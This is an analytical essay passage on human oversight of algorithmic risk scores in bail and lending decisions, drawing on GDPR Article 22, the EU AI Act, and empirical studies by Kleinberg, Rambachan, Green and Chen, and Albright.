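Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Even then, the safeguards include the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

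The word "solely" looks like a loophole, since an organisation could escape the prohibition by having an employee sign off on whatever the machine produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its methods, but kept the details of the calculation secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

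The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer's application when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the rules would not apply to SCHUFA, and the woman would have no way to find out how it had scored her, because the bank generally would not know.

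The CJEU's approach is stricter than the one in Loomis. The Wisconsin justices accepted the judge's account of what had mattered, whereas the CJEU looked at what lenders did with the score.

But people may frequently agree with a score for different reasons. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, it may be that nobody reads the files, or that a loan officer reads every one and finds two families whose need outweighs the risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses a similar case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Auditors of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed it in 95% of cases. The officers may have had good reason to trust the tool, or they may have stopped thinking for themselves.

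Article 22 leaves room for moral judgement but does not require it, because it does not specify what the human should consider. An applicant who can express a point of view can plead need or ask for mercy, but the official has no duty to give the plea any particular weight. Recital 71, an explanatory passage on which the CJEU relied, gives more detail about using sound statistics, correcting errors and preventing discrimination.

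Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under a European Commission proposal the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the member states' governments seemed to drop that change. In October 2026 the governments agreed a negotiating position on the wider package, but talks could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The existing article therefore still applies.

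The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A clerk only passing on a score would presumably not count as meaningful involvement. The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify.

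The UK test deals with token reviewers more directly than the word "solely" does. But a reviewer could pass it by carefully checking the data behind a score, without asking whether the applicant's need matters more than the risk. The consequences when a decision fails the test are also milder than in the EU, because the Act allows most solely automated decisions if people can learn about them, comment on them, contest them and obtain human intervention.

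### The AI Act's human overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

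Most of the abilities listed in Article 14 are for catching errors. The overall aim is wider, because oversight is meant to reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. An overseer may also disregard an output for reasons other than error, so a welfare officer could do so out of mercy, but Article 14 does not require this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes judgements about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks. That is a sensible view of what oversight is for, but Article 14 does not list such judgements.

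These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law's preamble attributes the postponements to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

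### Green's critique and the moral crumple zone

Ben Green, who worked with Chen on the experiments described earlier, thinks laws like these rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do what the policies require of them. Worse, the policies make flawed tools seem legitimate, because a government that can point to a human overseer appears to have dealt with the flaws.

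The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described part of the difficulty in 1983. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the system is doing it properly. Expertise does not solve this problem. In a study described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and radiologists at every level of experience became much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

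Sometimes the workplace makes it hard for people to override an algorithm. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had too much work, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

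Loomis illustrates Green's point about legitimacy. The justices knew that COMPAS was secret, that nobody had validated it in Wisconsin, and that some studies suggested it was biased against minorities. These could have been reasons to keep it out of sentencing until someone had resolved these problems. But they thought written warnings would be enough because a judge had the final say.

Oversight can also put the blame in the wrong place. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can take the blame for a technological system's failure even when they had little control over it, protecting the system as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little preparation. Attributing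 the crash to pilot error can obscure how the automation and the training made those errors more likely.

A bail judge has far more control than those pilots did, and a tool can shield a judge from blame, as in Albright's model. But it protects only judges who follow its advice. A judge who releases someone out of mercy, against a recommendation to detain, bears the blame alone if the defendant commits a crime. Overriding the tool is therefore least attractive in the cases where the division-of-labour argument depends on it.

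### What effective oversight needs

The best reply to Green is that much of this evidence is about catching errors. Bainbridge's problem arises when the machine is better at a task than the person checking it, and COMPAS was not adopted because it was better than judges at deciding when to show mercy. A judge who cannot tell whether a 40% risk should be 30% may still see that a child will be left without a carer. If so, the critique weakens Article 14, which emphasises noticing malfunctions, more than it weakens the original argument for dividing the labour.

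This reply has limits, because Green and Chen's experiments suggest that a score can also change how much weight people give to risk. But removing the human would be worse for mercy, since a rule based on the score alone leaves no way to consider it. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, rather than simply handing decisions to algorithms. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted it.

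Gaube and colleagues accept much of the criticism, and warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They recommend designing it better, with trained people in assigned roles and several layers of review. One person might correct individual outputs while another looks for patterns over weeks or months. The second kind of review could help a good deal with crowding out, because a judge is unlikely to notice that need has gradually counted for less over a year of decisions, but someone with all the data might.

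Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the harm a system causes. In bail decisions, a merciful release could easily count as a failure by this measure if the defendant later committed a crime. To assess mercy fairly, the measure would also have to include the harm that detention would have done.

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, real freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing risks while considering everyone the decision affects.

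A Kentucky judge in 2011 could easily intervene but had little information for evaluating the system's output. The European Data Protection Supervisor stresses that people must be free to override a system without fearing the consequences, but a judge who releases someone always risks bad publicity.

Of the four conditions, only fitting intentions concerns what the overseer cares about, and the EDPS doubts that individuals can maintain such intentions on their own. In an experiment it cites, with 1,400 professionals in lending and human resources, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The EDPS also says that oversight involves ethical judgement. Where staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, it wants organisations to presume that the process is automated and build in safeguards accordingly, even if a person signs the decision.

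A judge could meet all four conditions and still give too little weight to the defendant's child. If the score has made the judge give more weight to risk, the judge will think detention is the right decision and see no reason to override the score.

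## The view that shifting the weights corrects human error and bias

Some people defend risk scores on the grounds that judges who have never seen one already weigh some considerations more than others, and nobody chose those weights either. If the weights come largely from mood, prejudice and guesswork, a score that pulls judges towards a goal written into law may make their decisions fairer, even if they never notice its influence. On this view, crowding out a consideration is a loss only if it deserved the weight it had before.

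### What moves judges without a tool

Much of the evidence appears in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, a review by the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021). Judges in Louisiana give sentences about 6% longer after an upset loss by Louisiana State University's football team, and the effect is larger for judges who studied there. Judges' decisions also depend on the cases they have just heard. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth.

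New York's courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so over thousands of cases each judge sees much the same mix of circumstances. The traditional defence of discretion, that judges respond to the circumstances of each case, therefore can't explain the gap between judges, which has to come from the judges themselves. A lenient judge may think jail is worse than a strict judge does, and so have a higher threshold for detention, which means the gap need not come from error. Still, whether a defendant goes home can depend on which judge is on shift, and neither judge has ever had to state or defend a threshold.

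Judges also predict reoffending badly. In the late 1970s, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between these predictions and what the defendants had done was about 0.2, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the random assignment of judges to estimate the average misconduct risk of white and Black defendants in New York City. After allowing for differences in risk, they attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the unequal impact of judges' decisions. Few people would object if automated advice reduced that part of a judge's weighting.

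Irrelevant factors such as football may influence judges because judges often don't care very much about the facts that should decide the case. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges, treats such influence as a sign of indifference. If this is right, it counts against the crowding-out view, because mercy and need cannot lose much weight to a risk score if they had little to begin with. But a small influence can also sway a judge who cares a great deal about both sides of a finely balanced case, so a football effect doesn't prove indifference.

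### What advice does to inconsistency

Advice can make people more consistent with one another, at least when there is a right answer. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, asked 643 people in the United States to estimate the prices of 30 Manhattan apartments and then review their estimates. People who reviewed them without help changed 29% of them and became barely more accurate. People who saw a statistical model's estimates changed 67%. Their average error fell by about $105,000, and their average distance from the group's mean estimate fell by about $122,000.

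The gain in consistency is unsurprising, since estimates that move towards the same number also move closer together. The gain in accuracy depended on the model being good. Estimates of an apartment's price can also be checked against the actual price, but there is no comparable way to check how much mercy a defendant should have received. The experiment therefore supports using advice in the prediction step, but provides little evidence about the decision step.

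In another part of the experiment, which is more relevant to moral judgement, some participants got no price advice. Instead, software picked out pairs of apartments that they had probably ranked differently from most people and prompted them to look again. Their average error fell by about $33,000 and their distance from the mean by about $26,000. This method needs only other people's comparisons, not true answers, so a court could in principle use it to show judges pairs of their own sentences that look out of order. It would also nudge an unusually merciful judge towards the majority. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues accept that variation between people sometimes reflects their moral stances, and they recommend such tools only where consistency is desirable.

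### The New York bail study

The best-known evidence that judges could do better comes from Kleinberg and colleagues, who studied about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant. They trained a model on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, using facts such as the charge and the criminal record.

Comparing the model with the judges is difficult because outcomes are known only for defendants the judges released. The model may rate a detained defendant as low risk, but the judge may have seen something in the courtroom that is not in the file. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem.

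The researchers dealt with part of this problem by using the differences between lenient and strict judges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lenient judges release 85 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 75. The researchers know how the lenient judges' 85 behaved after release, so they have the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of them to detain. That leaves 75 people free, as many as the strict judges released, and nobody has to guess how a detained person would have behaved. The courts assign cases at random, so both kinds of judge began with similar defendants. If 8 of the algorithm's 75 miss court and 11 of the strict judges' 75 do, the algorithm has chosen better, as it did in the real data.

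In this comparison, the algorithm can only detain additional people. The study's most famous figure comes from a simulation in which the algorithm ranks everyone, so it also releases some people whom judges had detained. The researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how those people would have behaved. The simulation suggested that the city could cut crime by up to 24% with the same number of people in jail.

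"Crime" in that figure means failing to appear in court. Under the judges, about 11 of every 100 defendants were released and then missed court. The algorithm would have reduced this to 8 or 9, entirely by changing who was jailed. Judges released about half of the defendants the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those they released missed court. They also jailed many people the algorithm rated as safe.

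In the same simulation, the city could also use the improvement to jail about 42% fewer people, with the same number of missed court dates. This strongly supports the view, because it means a tool that measures only risk can do a great deal to protect liberty, which it does not measure. But someone has to choose to use the tool that way, and the simulation did not include judges who might disagree with the algorithm.

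Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges by predicting from the case file whether a judge would release someone. Following the model's predictions would have produced better results than the judges' actual decisions did. So when judges departed from their usual practice, perhaps because of something they saw in court, they tended to make worse choices. The researchers therefore concluded that judges treat noise as information. But they measured "worse" by missed court dates and similar outcomes, and some of those departures may have been acts of mercy, which would look like noise in this test.

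### Weights that outsiders can inspect

Outsiders can find a formula's weights more easily than a judge's, as the weight of age in COMPAS showed. Ludwig and Mullainathan add that an algorithm's weights are also easier to change. Researchers have long shown that employers discriminate when they read CVs, and Ludwig and Mullainathan think little has changed in two decades. An auditor with access to an algorithm can change one fact in a file and see how far the score moves, and the designers can then correct the formula.

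Ludwig and Mullainathan also describe algorithms as having "equity knobs", meaning that policymakers can adjust them to suit their own view of fairness. When Kleinberg and colleagues required the algorithm to release the same share of each racial group, the simulated fall in missed court dates was still about 23%. Equal release rates therefore reduced the benefit very little by this measure. People can debate whether that trade-off is acceptable because it has been measured, which no judge could do for their own idea of fairness.

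In November 2019, New York City introduced a tool built partly on these principles, which Ludwig and Mullainathan's research centre helped to develop. The city government set the thresholds for release by asking how many more people judges could release without more of them missing court.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool recommended release | 32% | 41% |
| New tool recommended release | 83.9% | 83.5% |

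These recommendations were nearly equal, but the judges' decisions created a three-point gap in favour of white defendants. *Hell Gate's NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* describes a later study by the Data Collaborative for Justice, which found that judges were more likely to ignore advice to release when the defendant was Black.

The argument from explicit weights has limits. A trade-off can exist in code without being public, as with COMPAS, and Ludwig and Mullainathan note that the people who build a tool sometimes set its thresholds on their own. More importantly, an auditor can read only the weights inside the tool. New York's thresholds open the trade-off between jail and missed court dates to debate, but the judge still decides privately how much a defendant's sick child matters. An audit of the algorithm will not show whether the score has led the judge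 to give the child less weight.

### Badly built tools

Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that many of the tools courts use have been no more accurate than judges or have had no effect on outcomes, and that some have treated racial groups unfairly. They blame how the tools were built. Agencies buy software they cannot evaluate, and no regulator requires the kind of trials that a new medicine must pass. Some agencies use predictions of who will reoffend to allocate places on social programmes, when they need to know who would benefit. Ludwig and Mullainathan call algorithms fragile because one poor design choice can ruin the result.

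Ludwig and Mullainathan also reject the idea that judges should follow a good algorithm as often as possible. An algorithm learns from far more cases than any judge sees, but a judge knows things about the defendant that are not in the data. Judges sometimes use that knowledge well and sometimes badly, and Ludwig and Mullainathan say nobody has fully worked out how to tell judges when they are using it well.

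The view risks becoming impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a failed tool was badly built. The best way to prevent this is to state in advance what a well-built tool should achieve, then test it with real judges. Until someone does that, the poor record of existing tools should count as some evidence against the view.

### The omitted payoff

The main objection to the bail study is that an apparent prediction error may be a choice in favour of another legitimate goal. Kleinberg and colleagues warned about this problem of omitted payoffs.

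In an invented example, a judge releases a 19-year-old with a 40% risk of missing court and detains a 40-year-old with a 30% risk. If a missed court date does 100 units of harm and jailing either defendant does 35, the threshold for detention is 35% for both, and the judge has got both decisions wrong. Swapping the decisions would still leave one person in jail, but it would cut the expected number of missed court dates by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.3. That is about as large as the improvement in the bail study.

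Now suppose the judge thinks youth is a reason for leniency, and puts the harm of jail at 45 for the 19-year-old and 25 for the 40-year-old. The thresholds become 45% and 25%, and both decisions are right. The table adds the expected harm from the person released to the harm of jailing the other.

| | Release the 19-year-old | Release the 40-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Jail is equally bad for both | 40 + 35 = 75 | 30 + 35 = 65 |
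| Jail is worse for the 19-year-old | 40 + 25 = 65 | 30 + 45 = 75 |

The algorithm's swap makes things worse by the second judge's values. A researcher who sees only the risks and the decisions cannot tell the two judges apart.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) think this probably happened in the bail research. They expect bail judges to be lenient with young defendants, as Virginia judges were at sentencing. If so, studies like Kleinberg's have overestimated how often judges make prediction errors. Since age is one of the best predictors of crime, the overestimate could be large.

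Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated the general problem. They chose bail partly for its narrow legal aim, and they checked whether judges might be accepting more missed court appearances to achieve something else. Although the algorithm was built to predict failure to appear, it also did better than the judges on rearrests, violent crime and racial disparity, so the judges were not letting people miss court in order to prevent more violence. But these checks cover only goals that can be measured from the data, and sparing a teenager from jail was not a recorded outcome.

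### Testing for mistakes while allowing for values

No amount of data on judges' decisions can show whether they make prediction mistakes without an assumption about what they value. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proved that if every fact about a defendant may affect how much the judge minds detaining them, any pattern of decisions is consistent with perfect predictions. To find mistakes, a researcher has to assume that some facts matter to the judge only because they help to predict risk.

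In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) used several versions of that assumption. In one, judges could have different thresholds depending on a defendant's race and whether the defendant was over 25. Within each group, the researchers looked for decisions that no single threshold could explain.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the most lenient judges release 90 of every 100 young defendants with a certain kind of record, and 9 of the 90 miss court. Even if all 10 in jail would have missed it too, the total would be at most 19. A stricter judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants, and 8 of them miss court. At most 11 of the 30 the judge detained would have missed it, or 37%, so the judge's threshold can be no higher than 37%. But the same judge also releases young defendants with worse records, and 45% of them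 miss court, so the threshold must be at least 45%. Leniency towards the young cannot explain this contradiction, because both groups are young, so the judge has misjudged the risks.

Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases and found that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes. These judges did not distinguish enough between low-risk and high-risk defendants. The result held under every assumption about values that the researchers tried, so leniency towards people under 25 as a group cannot explain all of the apparent error. This finding is much more modest than the 24% figure might suggest. The 20% is a minimum, so more judges may have made systematic mistakes, but the test does not show that most did.

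The age groups are also crude, so a judge who is gentler with an 18-year-old than with a 24-year-old could still fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk. The data do not record family circumstances either. Rambachan and Ludwig point out that these would undermine their conclusion if the same circumstance made someone more likely to miss court and made detention worse. Being a small child's only carer fits that description well, since the parent may miss a hearing because the child is ill. A judge who shows mercy to such a parent could count as mistaken under the test.

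Whether to act on the test also depends on values. Rambachan simulated replacing the judges who made mistakes with an algorithm. When the algorithm decided only the cases of defendants at the extremes of risk, where the mistakes occurred, outcomes never got worse and improved by up to 20%. When it decided all of those judges' cases, outcomes could be up to 25% worse, depending on how much harm detention does compared with a missed court date. These are worst-case estimates, but they support correcting particular errors over handing over the whole decision.

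### What the law lets a judge consider

Whether releasing the 19-year-old was an error depends partly on the law. Ludwig and Mullainathan defend the bail study's focus on failure to appear by noting that New York law made this the risk judges should consider. A judge there who detained someone to prevent a burglary was pursuing a goal the law did not allow, and a tool that returned the judge's attention to the risk of missing court would have brought the decision closer to what the law required.

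Leniency towards the young is harder to classify. A rule about which risk counts specifies what the judge should predict, but it doesn't settle how bad jail is or whether it is worse for a teenager. Releasing a young defendant is a mistake if the law makes attendance the only question, but a permissible use of discretion if the law leaves the harm of detention to the judge. The data cannot show which reading of the law is correct. New York also changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so whether a decision was proper could depend on when it was made.

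Judges can lawfully treat youth as a reason for leniency at sentencing, so sparing a riskier teenager is much weaker evidence of error there. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that predictions of reoffending are better suited to bail decisions. A sentencing judge who gives less weight to youth after seeing a risk score may be moving away from the legal standard.

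## Whether a score changes beliefs, weights or the cost of being wrong

If a risk score only changes what judges believe about risk, they still give liberty and need as much weight as before, and the officials who trust a human decision-maker are right. If it also makes judges give risk more weight, the people who fear that scores crowd out other concerns are right, at least about that tool. If it changes who gets blamed for a bad outcome, it could shift decisions in either direction. One large experiment was designed to separate beliefs from weights, and a change in Kentucky's bail law provides evidence about blame.

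### Why comparing decisions is not enough

Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges sentenced defendants in simulated cases. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a better-off one. As with the 83 law students, the score may have changed the judges' weights or only their beliefs. Repeating the experiment with 10,000 judges would measure the change in sentences more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

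Asking each judge how risky the defendant seems is the obvious way to tell these explanations apart, but the question itself could produce the effect the researcher wants to detect. It makes judges think about risk, whether or not they have seen a score.

Green and Chen avoided this by asking some participants only to predict risk and others only to make decisions. They then used the first group's predictions to estimate what the second group believed.

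### The bail and loan experiment

Green and Chen recruited 2,140 participants in May 2020 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants were ordinary Americans rather than judges or loan officers. 1,040 of them considered bail cases, and 1,100 considered applications for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, half the participants saw a risk score. Within each half, about three-quarters made decisions and the rest made predictions.

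The cases came from real records of 300 defendants and 300 borrowers. Participants read a short profile of each person, with facts such as a defendant's age, charge and previous arrests. The score was a percentage in steps of ten and came with no recommendation. The model that produced it was about as accurate as the tools courts use. Before they began, participants read an explanation of the main considerations, including those that compete with risk, and had to answer questions about it correctly.

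Each decision-maker ruled on 30 cases. Each predictor estimated the risk in 40 cases and could earn up to $1 for accuracy on top of the basic $3. Decision-makers got no bonus, which may matter for the loan results.

About 18 predictors in each condition estimated each case's risk, and Green and Chen used the average as the perceived risk. If predictors who saw the score estimated a defendant's risk at 40% on average, Green and Chen assumed that decision-makers who saw the score also believed the risk was 40%.

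The researchers then used a regression to estimate how the odds of a harsh decision depend on three things:

- the perceived risk
- whether the participant saw a score
- whether seeing a score changed the effect of perceived risk

The odds are the chance of a harsh decision divided by the chance of a lenient one, so a 75% chance of detention means odds of 3. The regression also accounted for some participants being harsher than others, differences between cases that perceived risk did not capture, and changes in participants over the course of the experiment.

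If a score changes only beliefs, the second and third items in the list should make no difference. Two people who both think a defendant's risk is 40% should be equally likely to detain, even if only one of them used a score to reach that estimate. The second item would measure a general reluctance to take chances, and the third a stronger reaction to rising risk.

### What happened to the decisions

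The score affected bail and loan decisions differently. For bail, each extra ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. For loans, the score hardly changed the effect of an extra ten points, but it roughly doubled the odds of rejection at most levels of perceived risk. The regression implies the following rates.

| | Perceived risk 30% | Perceived risk 60% |
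|---|---|---|
| Detained, no score | 28% | 70% |
| Detained, score shown | 22% | 79% |
| Loan rejected, no score | 9% | 36% |
| Loan rejected, score shown | 19% | 62% |

The two bail curves cross at a perceived risk of about 42%. Seeing a score made detention less likely below that level and more likely above it. Overall, participants who saw the score detained slightly fewer defendants (42.1% against 44.5%) and put the average defendant's risk slightly lower (38.9% against 40.6%). So even if the score made people give more weight to risk in bail decisions, it did not increase detention overall.

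But the benefit was uneven. Green and Chen report that the gap between Black and white defendants' detention rates widened from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points, though their average rates for each group imply a smaller rise, from 9.0 to 9.6. With or without the score, participants thought Black defendants were riskier on average, so responding more strongly to risk is worse for Black defendants as a group.

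The loan results are more surprising. Average perceived risk fell from 38.5% to 24.3% when people saw the score, but they rejected about the same share of applicants (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference that is not statistically significant). Something seems to have offset the drop in perceived risk, and Green and Chen conclude that participants became more reluctant to take risks.

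Participants did not report any such change. After making their decisions, they divided 100 points among four considerations according to how much an official should value each. For bail decisions, people who had not seen the score gave freedom an average of 25.8 points, and people who had seen it gave 26.7. For loan decisions, the figures for equity were 21.5 and 22.6. None of the differences was significant. On another question, people who had seen a score were less supportive of basing decisions on risk.

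This fits the idea that people's weights can shift without their noticing, as seems to have happened in Chang and colleagues' restaurant experiment on quantification fixation. It also fits the simpler possibility that the participants were right about themselves and their weights had not changed. The survey results cannot show which is correct, so the conclusion depends on whether Green and Chen measured perceived risk well enough.

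### Which effects come from a simulation

The paper's two main findings are that the change in weights increased the racial gap in detention by 1.9 percentage points and reduced government lending by 8.3. Green and Chen could not get these figures by comparing groups of participants, because isolating the effect of the weights would have required people with the new beliefs but the old weights, and nobody in the experiment had that combination.

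They simulated such people instead. They fitted one model of how participants predict and another of how participants decide, then applied both to 4,375 other defendants and 4,231 other loan applicants. For loans, the simulated results were:

| What the score changes | Share of applications rejected |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no score) | 22.2% |
| Beliefs only | 14.9% |
| Beliefs and weights | 23.2% |

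The 8.3 points are the difference between the last two rows. In bail decisions, the racial gap was 5.6 points when the score changed only beliefs and 7.5 when it changed both beliefs and weights. The change in weights lowered detention for both groups, by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants.

The simulation is a reasonable way to answer the question, but it cannot correct a mistake in the experiment. If the decision-makers' beliefs differed from the predictors', the 14.9% and 8.3 figures are both wrong.

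### Less disagreement could explain the bail result

Perceived risk in this experiment is an average, so it doesn't show how much people's estimates differ. If a score brings those estimates closer together, the average may stay the same while decisions change a good deal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every participant detains anyone whose risk they put above 45%. Without a score, their estimates for any one defendant form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then 77% of participants will detain a defendant if their average estimate is 60%, and 23% will if it is 30%. Now suppose a score reduces the standard deviation to 12 points without changing the averages.

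| Average estimate | Detained, scatter of 20 points | Detained, scatter of 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 89% |
| 30% | 23% | 11% |

Detention has become more common for the riskier defendant and less common for the safer one, as it did in the experiment. Every participant still has a threshold of 45%, so nobody is giving liberty less weight, but a researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that people had become more sensitive to risk.

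The published results fit this explanation well. According to the regression, participants were as likely to detain as to release when perceived risk was about 46% without the score and about 45% with it. With the score, the curve was steeper around almost the same midpoint, as would happen if participants disagreed less. The score plausibly reduced disagreement, since advice from a statistical model brought people's estimates of apartment prices closer together in an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. Green and Chen report an average scatter of about 22 points in participants' predictions, but this figure combines people who saw the score with people who did not. Separate figures for the two groups would help considerably in showing whether the explanation is right.

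The regression accounts for some participants being harsher in general, but not for equally harsh participants disagreeing about a particular defendant.

Green and Chen reply to a similar objection, that the score made people more confident in their estimates. They argue that confidence cannot explain the loan results, where rejections rose at every level of perceived risk, and so probably does not explain the bail results either. The score also made no significant difference to how confident participants said they felt.

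Neither reply addresses disagreement, since a group's estimates can move closer together without anyone feeling surer. The loan results are also weak evidence about bail. The score had different effects in the two settings, and Green and Chen say they do not know why, so the mechanisms may well have differed too.

They add that the cause hardly matters, because either way perceived risk has become a stronger determinant of who goes to jail. This is a good answer to concerns about the racial gap, but it doesn't settle whether scores crowd out liberty, because reducing disagreement is a change in beliefs that many people would welcome. The bail half of the experiment is therefore weak evidence for crowding out.

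### The loan result is harder to explain away

Less disagreement about risk cannot explain the loan results. Without the score, participants were more likely to reject than approve an applicant only when they perceived a risk of about 69% or higher, and nearly all applicants were well below that. Bringing estimates closer together should have made rejections rarer for those applicants, but with the score, rejections became more common at any given level of perceived risk.

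A better objection is that the decision-makers paid less attention to the score than the predictors did. Predictors were working for a bonus and the score was the best help they had, while decision-makers had no such incentive. If the score lowered predictors' estimates by 14 points and decision-makers' by only 3, the analysis would make decision-makers seem much more optimistic than they were. They would then look averse to risk when they had mostly ignored the score.

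Green and Chen reply that the score lowered perceived risk for 92% of applicants, yet almost half of these became more likely to be turned down. They argue that the objection would hold only if the score lowered predictors' estimates of those applicants' risk but raised decision-makers' estimates, which they consider implausible.

This reply does not account for chance. About 40 decision-makers in each condition ruled on any one applicant, so that applicant's rejection rate could easily differ by ten percentage points between the two conditions by chance. If decision-makers had ignored the score completely, about half of the applicants would have done worse and half better, which is close to the actual split of 48% to 52%.

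Other evidence in the paper supports Green and Chen better. Applicants whose perceived risk fell further also tended to do better in the decisions, so decision-makers did not ignore the score. If they had simply responded less than predictors did, an applicant whose perceived risk stayed the same should have had the same chance of a loan as before. The trend across applicants implies that such an applicant would be rejected about 7 percentage points more often. That looks like a real increase in caution, although few applicants were in that position, so the figure relies on extending the trend.

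The paper does not rule out that the predictors' 14-point drop came partly from learning what percentage is normal for a loan, and that the decision-makers' beliefs changed by less. Only 15% of the borrowers in the experiment had defaulted, but predictors without a score guessed 38.5%. People who have to give a percentage for something unfamiliar may choose a number near the middle of the scale. Decision-makers never have to name a number, and may just think "probably fine". The 69% figure makes this explanation more likely, because it is hard to believe that ordinary people would keep lending until default was twice as likely as repayment.

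Green and Chen also consider whether the score made people give less weight to the benefits of a loan, rather than more weight to the risk. They doubt it, and note that the result would be much the same. For crowding out, it would be exactly the same, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between the two harms. A family's need loses weight whether the official cares less about leaking roofs or more about default.

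The loan results are the best evidence in the experiment that a score can change weights, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. A simple improvement would be to ask decision-makers to estimate the risk of a few applicants after their last decision, when the question could no longer influence their choices.

Professionals might also behave differently, since a judge who has held thousands of bail hearings probably has more settled habits than someone deciding 30 cases online for $3. But Green and Chen cite evidence that reminders of risk make financial professionals more cautious too, and that experience does not prevent this. They also ran a smaller version of the bail experiment twice, five months apart. Detention rates for the same 100 defendants were almost identical both times, so participants were not just answering at random.

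### Kentucky's new advice

Albright studied how advice affected real judges in Kentucky, where a June 2011 law added advice to waive money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without changing how the tool calculated risk. The study covered about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013.

Albright sets out two theories with different predictions. If advice matters only because it gives judges information about risk, it should have changed nothing, since they could already learn the risk level. If advice makes a lenient mistake less damaging to the judge, judges should have become more lenient with the defendants the advice covered, but not with high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing.

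The second prediction was right. Before the law took effect, judges waived money bail for about 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. That share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, whose treatment barely changed. Judges still required money from more than half of the defendants who should not have had to pay under the law.

This comparison mixes many kinds of defendant, so Albright also compared defendants on either side of the border between moderate and high risk. After June 2011, judges were advised to be lenient with defendants who scored 13 points but not with those who scored 14. Judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail just below the border than just above it.

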